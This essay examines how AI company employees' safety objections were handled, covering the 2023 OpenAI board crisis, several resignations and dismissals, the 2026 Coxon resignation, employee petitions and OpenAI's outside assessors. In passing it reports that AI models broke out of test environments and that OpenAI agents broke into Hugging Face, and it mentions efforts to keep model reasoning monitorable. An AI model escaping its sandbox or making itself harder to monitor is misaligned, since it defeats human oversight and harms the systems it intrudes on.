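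Lund's testimony is harder to reconcile with Vaughan's account, because he said he had never heard such comments from NASA before. Lund was explaining why he had approved a launch that killed seven people, so he might have exaggerated the pressure, while Hardy had an interest in calling it routine. Vaughan explains convincingly why the evidence looked weak to NASA, but Lund's testimony better explains why weak evidence of danger became a reason to launch.

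Lund may also have partly changed his mind. He said Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, which suggests he took it as evidence as well as disapproval. In the private discussion, the managers considered tests in which O-rings had still sealed after technicians cut large pieces out of them. It is therefore not clear from his testimony how much he was pressured and how much he was persuaded.

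Better use of the evidence could have helped the engineers. The discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which made the link with temperature hard to see. The Commission later included the undamaged flights. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results, but the full set of flights is still much stronger evidence than a comparison of two sooty launches.

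Anonymity would not have supplied this evidence, and NASA would still have known the advice came from Thiokol. A rule that any unresolved technical objection stops a launch would have helped more, because Lund could have lost the argument about the data and still prevented the launch. An AI company could adopt the same rule for releases, though it would need a way to settle objections so that one mistaken employee could not block a model indefinitely.

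### What the OpenAI board objected to

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and was responsible for keeping it to its mission of benefiting humanity. In the fall of 2023, three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other three were independent directors: Helen Toner, who studied AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

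Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had waited until the majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several directors left. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. He sent it to them as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he hid it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

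Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. She was also the source of the claims that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Murati said she had heard the first claim from another executive. Sutskever did not check it with that executive or ask Brockman about the second. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to other people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him.

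These claims may have been true. Sutskever said he had since learned nothing that changed his view of one disputed episode, though he had learned that second-hand knowledge should be investigated further. But the memo gave the directors less independent evidence than its length suggested. If Murati had misunderstood something, Sutskever and all three of his readers might have repeated her mistake.

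Whether the directors fired Altman over safety or dishonesty depends partly on whether lying about safety counts as a safety issue. Toner said soon afterward that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the jury at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard her cite Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

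McCauley gave more detail in her deposition, which Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, excerpted. She agreed that six matters had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without safety review
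- his failure to tell the board before releasing ChatGPT
- his false claim that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board
- his false claim that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety review

Four of the six concern safety review or safety expertise. However, the directors did not identify in their testimony a model they considered too dangerous to release. Their main objection was that they could not oversee the company, including its safety, when its chief executive misled them. Sutskever similarly wrote in his memo that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence," according to the Piedmont Exedra (2026).

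OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, the company said the firm had found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, oversaw the investigation. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman, while Sutskever said he had no reason to question either man's independence.

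The OpenAI case is only a partial test of what happens to safety objections, because a company might respond differently to a warning about one model than to an attempt to remove its leader.

### From the firing to the return

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and announced it on Friday. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman left the company the same day. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning. He later called the board's conduct "amateur city" and said directors never gave him clear answers about their reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

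McCauley testified that over the weekend directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft pushed for Altman's return and a new board. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent. Sutskever told the lawyers he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but in this case his answer was "definitely 'No.'"

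The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and recalled that the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

On Sunday, November 19, the board said it stood by its decision. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati refused to put her name to a statement, which seems to have been this one. From that evening until Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could come back. Altman told her that D'Angelo was already looking for an arrangement the rest of the board would accept. On Sunday night, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella, who testified that "we wanted to hang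 on to the band," offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and Microsoft said it would also take OpenAI's other employees.

On Monday, staff told the board in a letter that they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Murati signed first, and more than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Early that Monday, she texted a Microsoft executive that the directors were close to resigning, and explained, "Ilya signed our petition." Sutskever was a director, so he had in effect demanded his own resignation. He then said publicly that he "deeply" regretted his part in the board's actions (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

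The other three directors held out until late Tuesday, when they agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Taylor and Summers. Altman initially had no board seat and accepted an investigation of the events. According to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026), Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two. He described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

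### Why Sutskever reversed himself

Sutskever testified in his deposition that he withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed." He gave the same reason at the trial in May 2026, where he called his reversal "a Hail Mary," a desperate last attempt. He had not foreseen this danger when he supported the firing, because he did not expect employees to feel strongly about it either way.

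This explanation fits one of the four readings of a retraction, that he judged the objection would do too much harm. His later behavior fits it too, because he repeated his criticism of Altman in court once OpenAI was no longer in danger. He still owned a stake worth about $7 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*, and testimony that damaged Altman could have reduced its value. But he was under oath and by then ran a competing company, so repeating the criticism was not purely against his interests.

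Social pressure probably contributed to Sutskever's reversal. Brockman said that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" before the firing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Brockman's wife, Anna, had cried and pleaded with Sutskever at OpenAI's offices to change his mind. Murati, Sutskever's main source for his memo, had also joined the other side, and participants in Asch's experiments gave way when an ally defected like this.

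Still, Sutskever testified that he deliberately avoided the internet that weekend and did not at first know about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans. Online support for Altman is therefore unlikely to have first made him waver. By the time he signed the letter, he must have known about the threatened departures, because the letter described them.

Money is harder to rule out as a motive. Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion, judging from a text message by another OpenAI executive that Heath described. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the firing he was not worried about losing his equity, and his lawyer told him not to say what he thought it was worth. The question covered only that Saturday, and he signed the letter about a day and a half later. He had risked the stake when he voted to fire Altman, but he may not have realized it, because he did not expect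 the staff to revolt. Wanting to save either the company or his fortune would have led him to sign.

Sutskever's public regret and his resignation message suggest that others might have persuaded him. In the message, posted in May 2024, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence under Altman and other leaders, according to Fortune (2024). But in 2025 and 2026, he still defended his reasons for the firing. He may have changed his mind and changed it back, but a simpler explanation is that the message was at least partly diplomatic. The executives did apparently persuade him of the narrower claim that OpenAI would collapse without Altman.

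Years later, Sutskever also said that the board's process was rushed, the directors were inexperienced and their legal advice "wasn't very good." Because he made these criticisms so much later, and they concern the process rather than the case against Altman, they don't show that he had decided by Monday morning that the case was weak.

The best explanation is that Sutskever thought the consequences of persisting had become too severe, and that pressure from other people had created those consequences. When hundreds of employees threaten to leave, they express disapproval and also endanger the company. Anonymity would have protected him only from the disapproval.

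With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the other three could still outvote Sutskever after his reversal and were not legally forced to give in. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and Toner testified that the firing had started with concerns he brought to her. Once he publicly regretted the firing, employees had even less reason to believe that the directors knew something they could not share.

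It is less clear that Murati retracted anything. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time." *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she testified that her concerns were entirely about management and that the board had not followed a trustworthy or open process. Someone can consistently complain about an executive and still oppose firing him this way. However, Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realizing "that she was the wind." Murati also did not tell her staff that her complaints had helped cause the dismissal.

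The directors had treated Murati, an important source, as if she were a committed ally. Before announcing the firing, they could have asked her whether she would defend it publicly to the staff. If she had refused, they would have known they needed another interim leader, a fuller public explanation or a different plan.

### Loyalty or a cascade

One view of the staff letter is that employees sincerely believed in Altman and the company. They had not seen the memo, and the board gave them no examples of what he had done wrong, so they had little reason to accept the decision. They risked their unvested equity and openly defied the board by threatening to leave. More than 95 percent of them signed, and even if some felt pushed, it would be strange to dismiss such broad support as entirely insincere.

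Another view is that money and peer pressure drove them. When the board fired Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Staff could see who had signed, starting with senior executives. Once hundreds had signed, many people's thresholds for signing would have been met, and anyone who declined might have had to explain why to almost everyone they worked with.

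Microsoft's offer made signing less risky, but it is unclear how much employees knew about the terms. According to Heath, an OpenAI executive estimated during the talks that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares, or $29 billion with them. The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, though founders and other early staff would have received far more than most. Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match OpenAI employees' compensation, but only after most of them had signed.

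Signing could also make financial sense for someone who privately supported the board. Suppose an employee holds $3 million in OpenAI equity and believes it will be worth nothing if most of the staff leave. Refusing to sign would not protect the money, because one missing name would not keep the others from leaving. Signing also risked much less than resigning, because the letter said only that signers might move to Microsoft.

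Rosie Campbell, an OpenAI safety researcher, gave a reason that neither view covers. According to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she testified that she signed the letter because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. If other safety-minded employees reasoned the same way, the letter made the board's concerns look less widely shared than they were.

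We can't tell from the number of signatures how many people signed for each reason. Murati and Sutskever signed even though they had complained about Altman, and Campbell signed out of concern about Microsoft. An anonymous poll before the letter circulated could have separated private support for Altman from public support. A record of when each person signed would also help test whether people were imitating each other. Imitation would be a weaker explanation if most people signed within minutes, before they could see a long list of names, than if signing sped up as the list grew.

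Whatever their motives, the employees were a much more powerful coalition than the directors. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff. Recruiting more supporters does not necessarily help a safety objection succeed, because its opponents can recruit supporters too.

### What the other directors had

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo faced much of the same pressure for more than a day after Sutskever gave way. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer had also tried to get her to reverse her decision. Their position differed from his in several ways.

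None of them depended on OpenAI for a career, and as independent directors they were supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Toner and McCauley also went to its offices less often than Sutskever, who had spent years building the company with the people who now wanted him to back down. "I felt like I put my life into it," he said at the trial.

The other three directors who had voted to fire Altman could also rely on one another. Sutskever had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley before the weeks leading up to the firing, and at one point that fall he had supported removing Toner from the board because of an article she had published. His closest collaborator on the case against Altman was Murati, so he lost his main ally when she changed sides.

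Perhaps the most important difference was that Toner did not think OpenAI's collapse was necessarily the worst outcome. The independent directors were also more open to merging with Anthropic, so they could imagine a future for OpenAI's work without Altman. Sutskever disliked the merger and was determined to save the company, so the warning that OpenAI would fall apart was more persuasive to him than to them.

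OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a less flattering explanation during Sutskever's deposition, when she asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant maker linked to the husband of an Anthropic founder. Toner had also recently praised Anthropic in print. These facts may have made it harder for employees to accept Toner as a neutral judge of what OpenAI's mission required, though they do not show that she wanted to help a competitor.

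The independence that helped these directors resist pressure also made it harder for them to win. They had few personal ties to the staff, and no executive the staff trusted was willing to explain the decision from inside the company. They did not publish their evidence while it could still have influenced employees. D'Angelo was negotiating before Sutskever signed the letter, so the three were not equally determined to keep Altman out.

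By holding out, they secured an investigation and a board that initially excluded Altman. Sutskever's signature alone would not have secured those terms. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended. Campbell testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

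## AI employees who objected and left or were dismissed

Sutskever took back his objection to Altman and formally stayed at OpenAI for another six months. Other AI employees have kept their objections and resigned or been dismissed, which left those objections without their main advocates inside the company.

### Google in 2020 and 2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from training text and their ability to produce fluent but misleading prose. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. She asked who had reviewed it and why they objected, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also criticized the company's diversity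 efforts on an internal mailing list. In early December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper overlooked work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that it had reached reviewers only a day before it was due. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, responded that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of their literature review. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologized that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company, but Google did not rehire Gebru.

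Mitchell then reportedly used an automated script to search her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data outside the company. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, because collecting evidence of retaliation may break a data rule. Google changed how it handled some departures but went on building larger language models. The paper came out in March 2021.

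### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had much more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Less than two weeks later, the board set up a safety committee that included Altman. Leike joined Anthropic.

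Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, had left a month earlier. He told Fortune that August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI had left, and that people were giving up individually rather than as a group. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, resigned in October, partly to publish more freely, and OpenAI disbanded his team as well.

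OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had only shared a document of safety ideas with outside researchers for comment, after removing the sensitive parts, and that colleagues often did the same. He had also sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security, and said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied this.

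### A product launch in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode," which would allow erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She had told colleagues she doubted that OpenAI could keep the feature away from teenagers or adequately block child-exploitation content. Some of the company's researchers and outside advisers also had doubts about it. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation absolutely false.

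The two sides at least broadly agreed about what Mitchell and Aschenbrenner had done, but in Beiermeister's case an outsider would first need to find out whether any discrimination took place.

The Financial Times reported in March that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. Her side had won, at least for a time, but remaining employees and investors had also raised concerns, so her warning may have made little difference.

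### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a researcher who objected to the whole race to build more capable AI, not to a particular release. He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and private companies should not be making this decision alone.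 He suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary. An internal hotline could have done little with this objection, because compliance officers don't have the power to withdraw a company from the race.

Coxon told Axios that he quit two months before his equity would vest, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Giving up that equity makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-serving. But he had spent only about four months at Anthropic, or six weeks according to some critics. He also did not work on safety, so he may have known less about the company's precautions than a member of its safety team.

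His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo counted 169 million views of the first post by September 13. Leike's resignation had drawn about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. A view may last less than a second, so these numbers measure exposure better than persuasion.

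Paddo attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who confirmed what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." At OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution, and two safety staff members said AI companies should slow down.

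The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they had hidden once they see others do so, as in Kuran's model. That may be partly right, since Coxon had written that executives voiced fears in private that they played down in the press. But more than a thousand AI company staff had signed a public statement in July calling for a slower pace, so many of these views were not secret. The public was also more alert than in 2024, after OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. Hubinger replied so quickly that nobody can tell how far Coxon's posts would have spread without him.

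Anthropic's official statement pointed to the strength of its safeguards, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." A day earlier, he had written in an essay on pacing AI development that pacing did not mean halting model training. Amodei thus shared Coxon's concern about the danger but rejected a ban.

Anthropic also pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised something similar on September 12. Given these pledges, it is too strong to say, as paddo does, that the agreement required no sacrifice from Anthropic and changed nothing. But the summer's break-ins had already put both companies under pressure, and they might have made these promises without Coxon.

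### The effect in Congress

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's posts. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI.

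Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that the response was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom took a strong part in AI debates. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, responded that he was working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune. But Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it for quite a while, and Sanders had also started drafting before Coxon resigned.

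The House was due to meet on only four more days before the November election, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of treating AI as urgent. Many Democrats called it a matter for 2027. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. In those first days, Coxon won attention and promises but did not change any law.

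Coxon also agreed to testify before the New York City Council on October 5, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay for reported violations. Coxon's warning would not have qualified, because he had not accused either company of breaking a rule.

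### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face was the most serious of the summer's incidents. OpenAI let two outside organizations examine its internal records of the attack: Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. They published their report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the technical contact for their investigation.

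OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about a month later. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was coordinating with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can catch bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had coined the term "pacing."

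The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. OpenAI said at the time that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which includes a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Each also gave a separate account on X.

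| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
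| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

They also denied leaking information for a September news article about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra models harder to monitor, and wrote that the article had undermined their own work. Colleagues had also heard rumors about a memo to the board, but OpenAI had never raised this with them.

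The case differs from Leike's and Coxon's because none of the three described a decision they had opposed just before their dismissal. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, but the specific disputes were about how they had handled information and how closely they had worked with outsiders.

OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it also said the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI published no details. METR, which had dealt with Korbak, declined to comment.

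The letter asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with external safety groups. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with these recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

### What happened to outside access

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on November 16 the company named METR as one of four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, together with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run yet and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's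 monitoring again.

But the assessors have much less freedom than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

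These rules let an assessor check many of OpenAI's claims about its models, but they make it hard for employees to raise objections through the assessor. An employee who isn't approved to speak with Apollo couldn't warn it about a concealed test result without OpenAI learning of the contact. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Korbak said the program showed that Altman had overpromised when he offered "employee-like access".

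### Why outsiders can seldom identify retaliation

Even if the three did break OpenAI's rules, their dismissal could still have been retaliation. It was retaliation if the company would have kept someone who broke the same rules but had never pressed for outside scrutiny.

Suppose 30 employees at a company have each shared a document without proper approval, and 10 of them are outspoken about safety. The company dismisses three, all of them outspoken. If it had picked three of the 30 at random, the chance of this would be about 3 percent, so the dismissals would look suspicious. But they would be no evidence of retaliation if only those three had broken the rule. Even with all 30 breaking it, there could be an innocent explanation if the three had shared far more sensitive documents than the rest.

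Outsiders seldom know any of these numbers. The company has the investigation files but may withhold them to protect other employees' privacy or its position in a future lawsuit. The former employees may be unable to publish documents to defend themselves without breaching confidentiality, which is particularly awkward for people accused of mishandling information. A court could order both sides to produce evidence, but a private settlement would end the case before the public saw much of it. Motives can also be mixed. A manager might punish a genuine violation more harshly because the employee had been a nuisance, perhaps without realizing it.

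A dismissed employee's colleagues often know little more about the case than the public does, and they have to decide how to behave before anyone settles the dispute. Suppose a researcher with $5 million in unvested stock talks regularly to an outside evaluator. If dismissals raise the researcher's estimate of the chance of being fired for these conversations from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the expected cost of talking to the evaluator rises from $5,000 to $100,000. The estimate can rise this much even if the company had good reasons for the dismissals, because the researcher doesn't know what those reasons were.

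A justified dismissal need not discourage other staff from speaking up if the company explains it. Staff who learn that a colleague was dismissed for selling trade secrets can keep talking to evaluators without worrying. Where privacy prevents an explanation, the company can at least publish exact rules on what employees may share and with whom, as the three researchers asked OpenAI to do.

The evidence that the dismissals discouraged OpenAI's staff from raising concerns is still weak. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next." They may well have heard this from people inside, but they had also just lost their jobs and wanted the company to change course. An anonymous survey before and after the dismissals would be much better evidence. So would a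 count of the employees who approach the embedded assessors, though OpenAI's approval rules could also keep that number low.

### Does leaving strengthen an objection?

Leaving gives some people more freedom to speak. Brundage wanted fewer limits on what he could publish, and Korbak could publicly accuse OpenAI of retreating from a promise, which few employees would do. Someone who gives up equity to leave also shows that they take the danger seriously. But former employees remain bound by confidentiality, and what they know soon goes out of date because they can no longer see new test results. They also can't argue inside the company against the next release.

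How much a resignation weakens a company's safety work depends on the objector's job. Coxon helped to make Anthropic's models more capable, so its safety work lost nobody when he quit. Leike led the OpenAI team responsible for the problem that worried him, and the company dissolved the team after he left. If managers still listen, a safety researcher who is hard to replace therefore has a stronger reason to stay than someone whose work adds to the danger.

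Resigning also lets objectors choose when to go public. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so his own account of his reasons reached the public first. Korbak, Balesni and Wang spent a week answering a charge that OpenAI had already made in the press. Someone who resigns has a better chance of keeping the public argument on the hazard, because a company that dismisses an objector can shift it to the objector's conduct.

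Coxon's case suggests that leaving is most effective when allies stay. In Asch's experiments, a participant whose partner left the room had to hold out alone. Hubinger and his colleagues held out after Coxon left, and as current staff they could also confirm that Coxon, a newcomer from another department, had described the company's fears accurately. Anthropic could not easily attribute their confirmation to ignorance or a grudge. If they had resigned with him, the warning might have drawn more attention that week, but Anthropic would have had fewer people left to press for the slower pace that its chief executive had just endorsed.

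## Joint letters and petitions by AI employees

Hubinger and the others who backed Coxon each posted separately. AI employees have also objected together, in letters and petitions with anywhere from 13 to more than 3,000 signers. If objections usually fail because the objector is alone, those with more signers should have achieved more and put each signer at less risk.

### Google and military work

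In 2017, Google began helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The next spring, employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. More than 3,000 had signed by that summer, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. That was about 4 percent of the roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company. The letter circulated inside Google, and the version that newspapers printed carried no names.

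Google's managers defended the project at first. About a dozen employees resigned over it, and in June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. The company then published principles that ruled out AI weapons but allowed other military work.

Without help from senior executives, these employees made management give up work it was already doing and wanted to continue. But the concession cost Google little money. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed that some of them expected it to lead to much more. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons, less than seven years after making it.

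Few of the signers went further than signing. Only about one person resigned for every 250 who signed the Maven petition. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers what they would do if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. The comparison is loose, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon, most Google employees are not machine learning researchers, and only 17 percent of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. But the students in the Amsterdam experiment also predicted they would act much more boldly than they did.

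A similar petition at Google later failed. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of the lab, asked its leaders to end contracts with military organizations. Four of them told Time magazine that August that they had received no meaningful response. About the same share of staff had signed in 2018, so the share can't explain the different results. But far fewer people signed in 2024, and their demand threatened more revenue. One contract that worried them, with the Israeli government, was part of a $1.2 billion deal that Google shared with Amazon.

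Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees, some anonymous, signed the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided* in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept terms that Anthropic had refused, and the signers asked their own leaders to refuse them too if they allowed mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human oversight. Altman said he shared these limits. Within days OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said ruled out both uses, though critics doubted that the wording did. The letter may have led OpenAI to insist on firmer terms, but Altman might have asked for the same terms without it.

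### Thirteen signers in 2024

The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 had 13 signers, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees and two with ties to Google DeepMind. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists the four principles they wanted AI companies to accept. Companies would stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organizations. They would also let employees discuss risks publicly if employees protected trade secrets, and would not retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

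Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. The six included all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company who signed by name.

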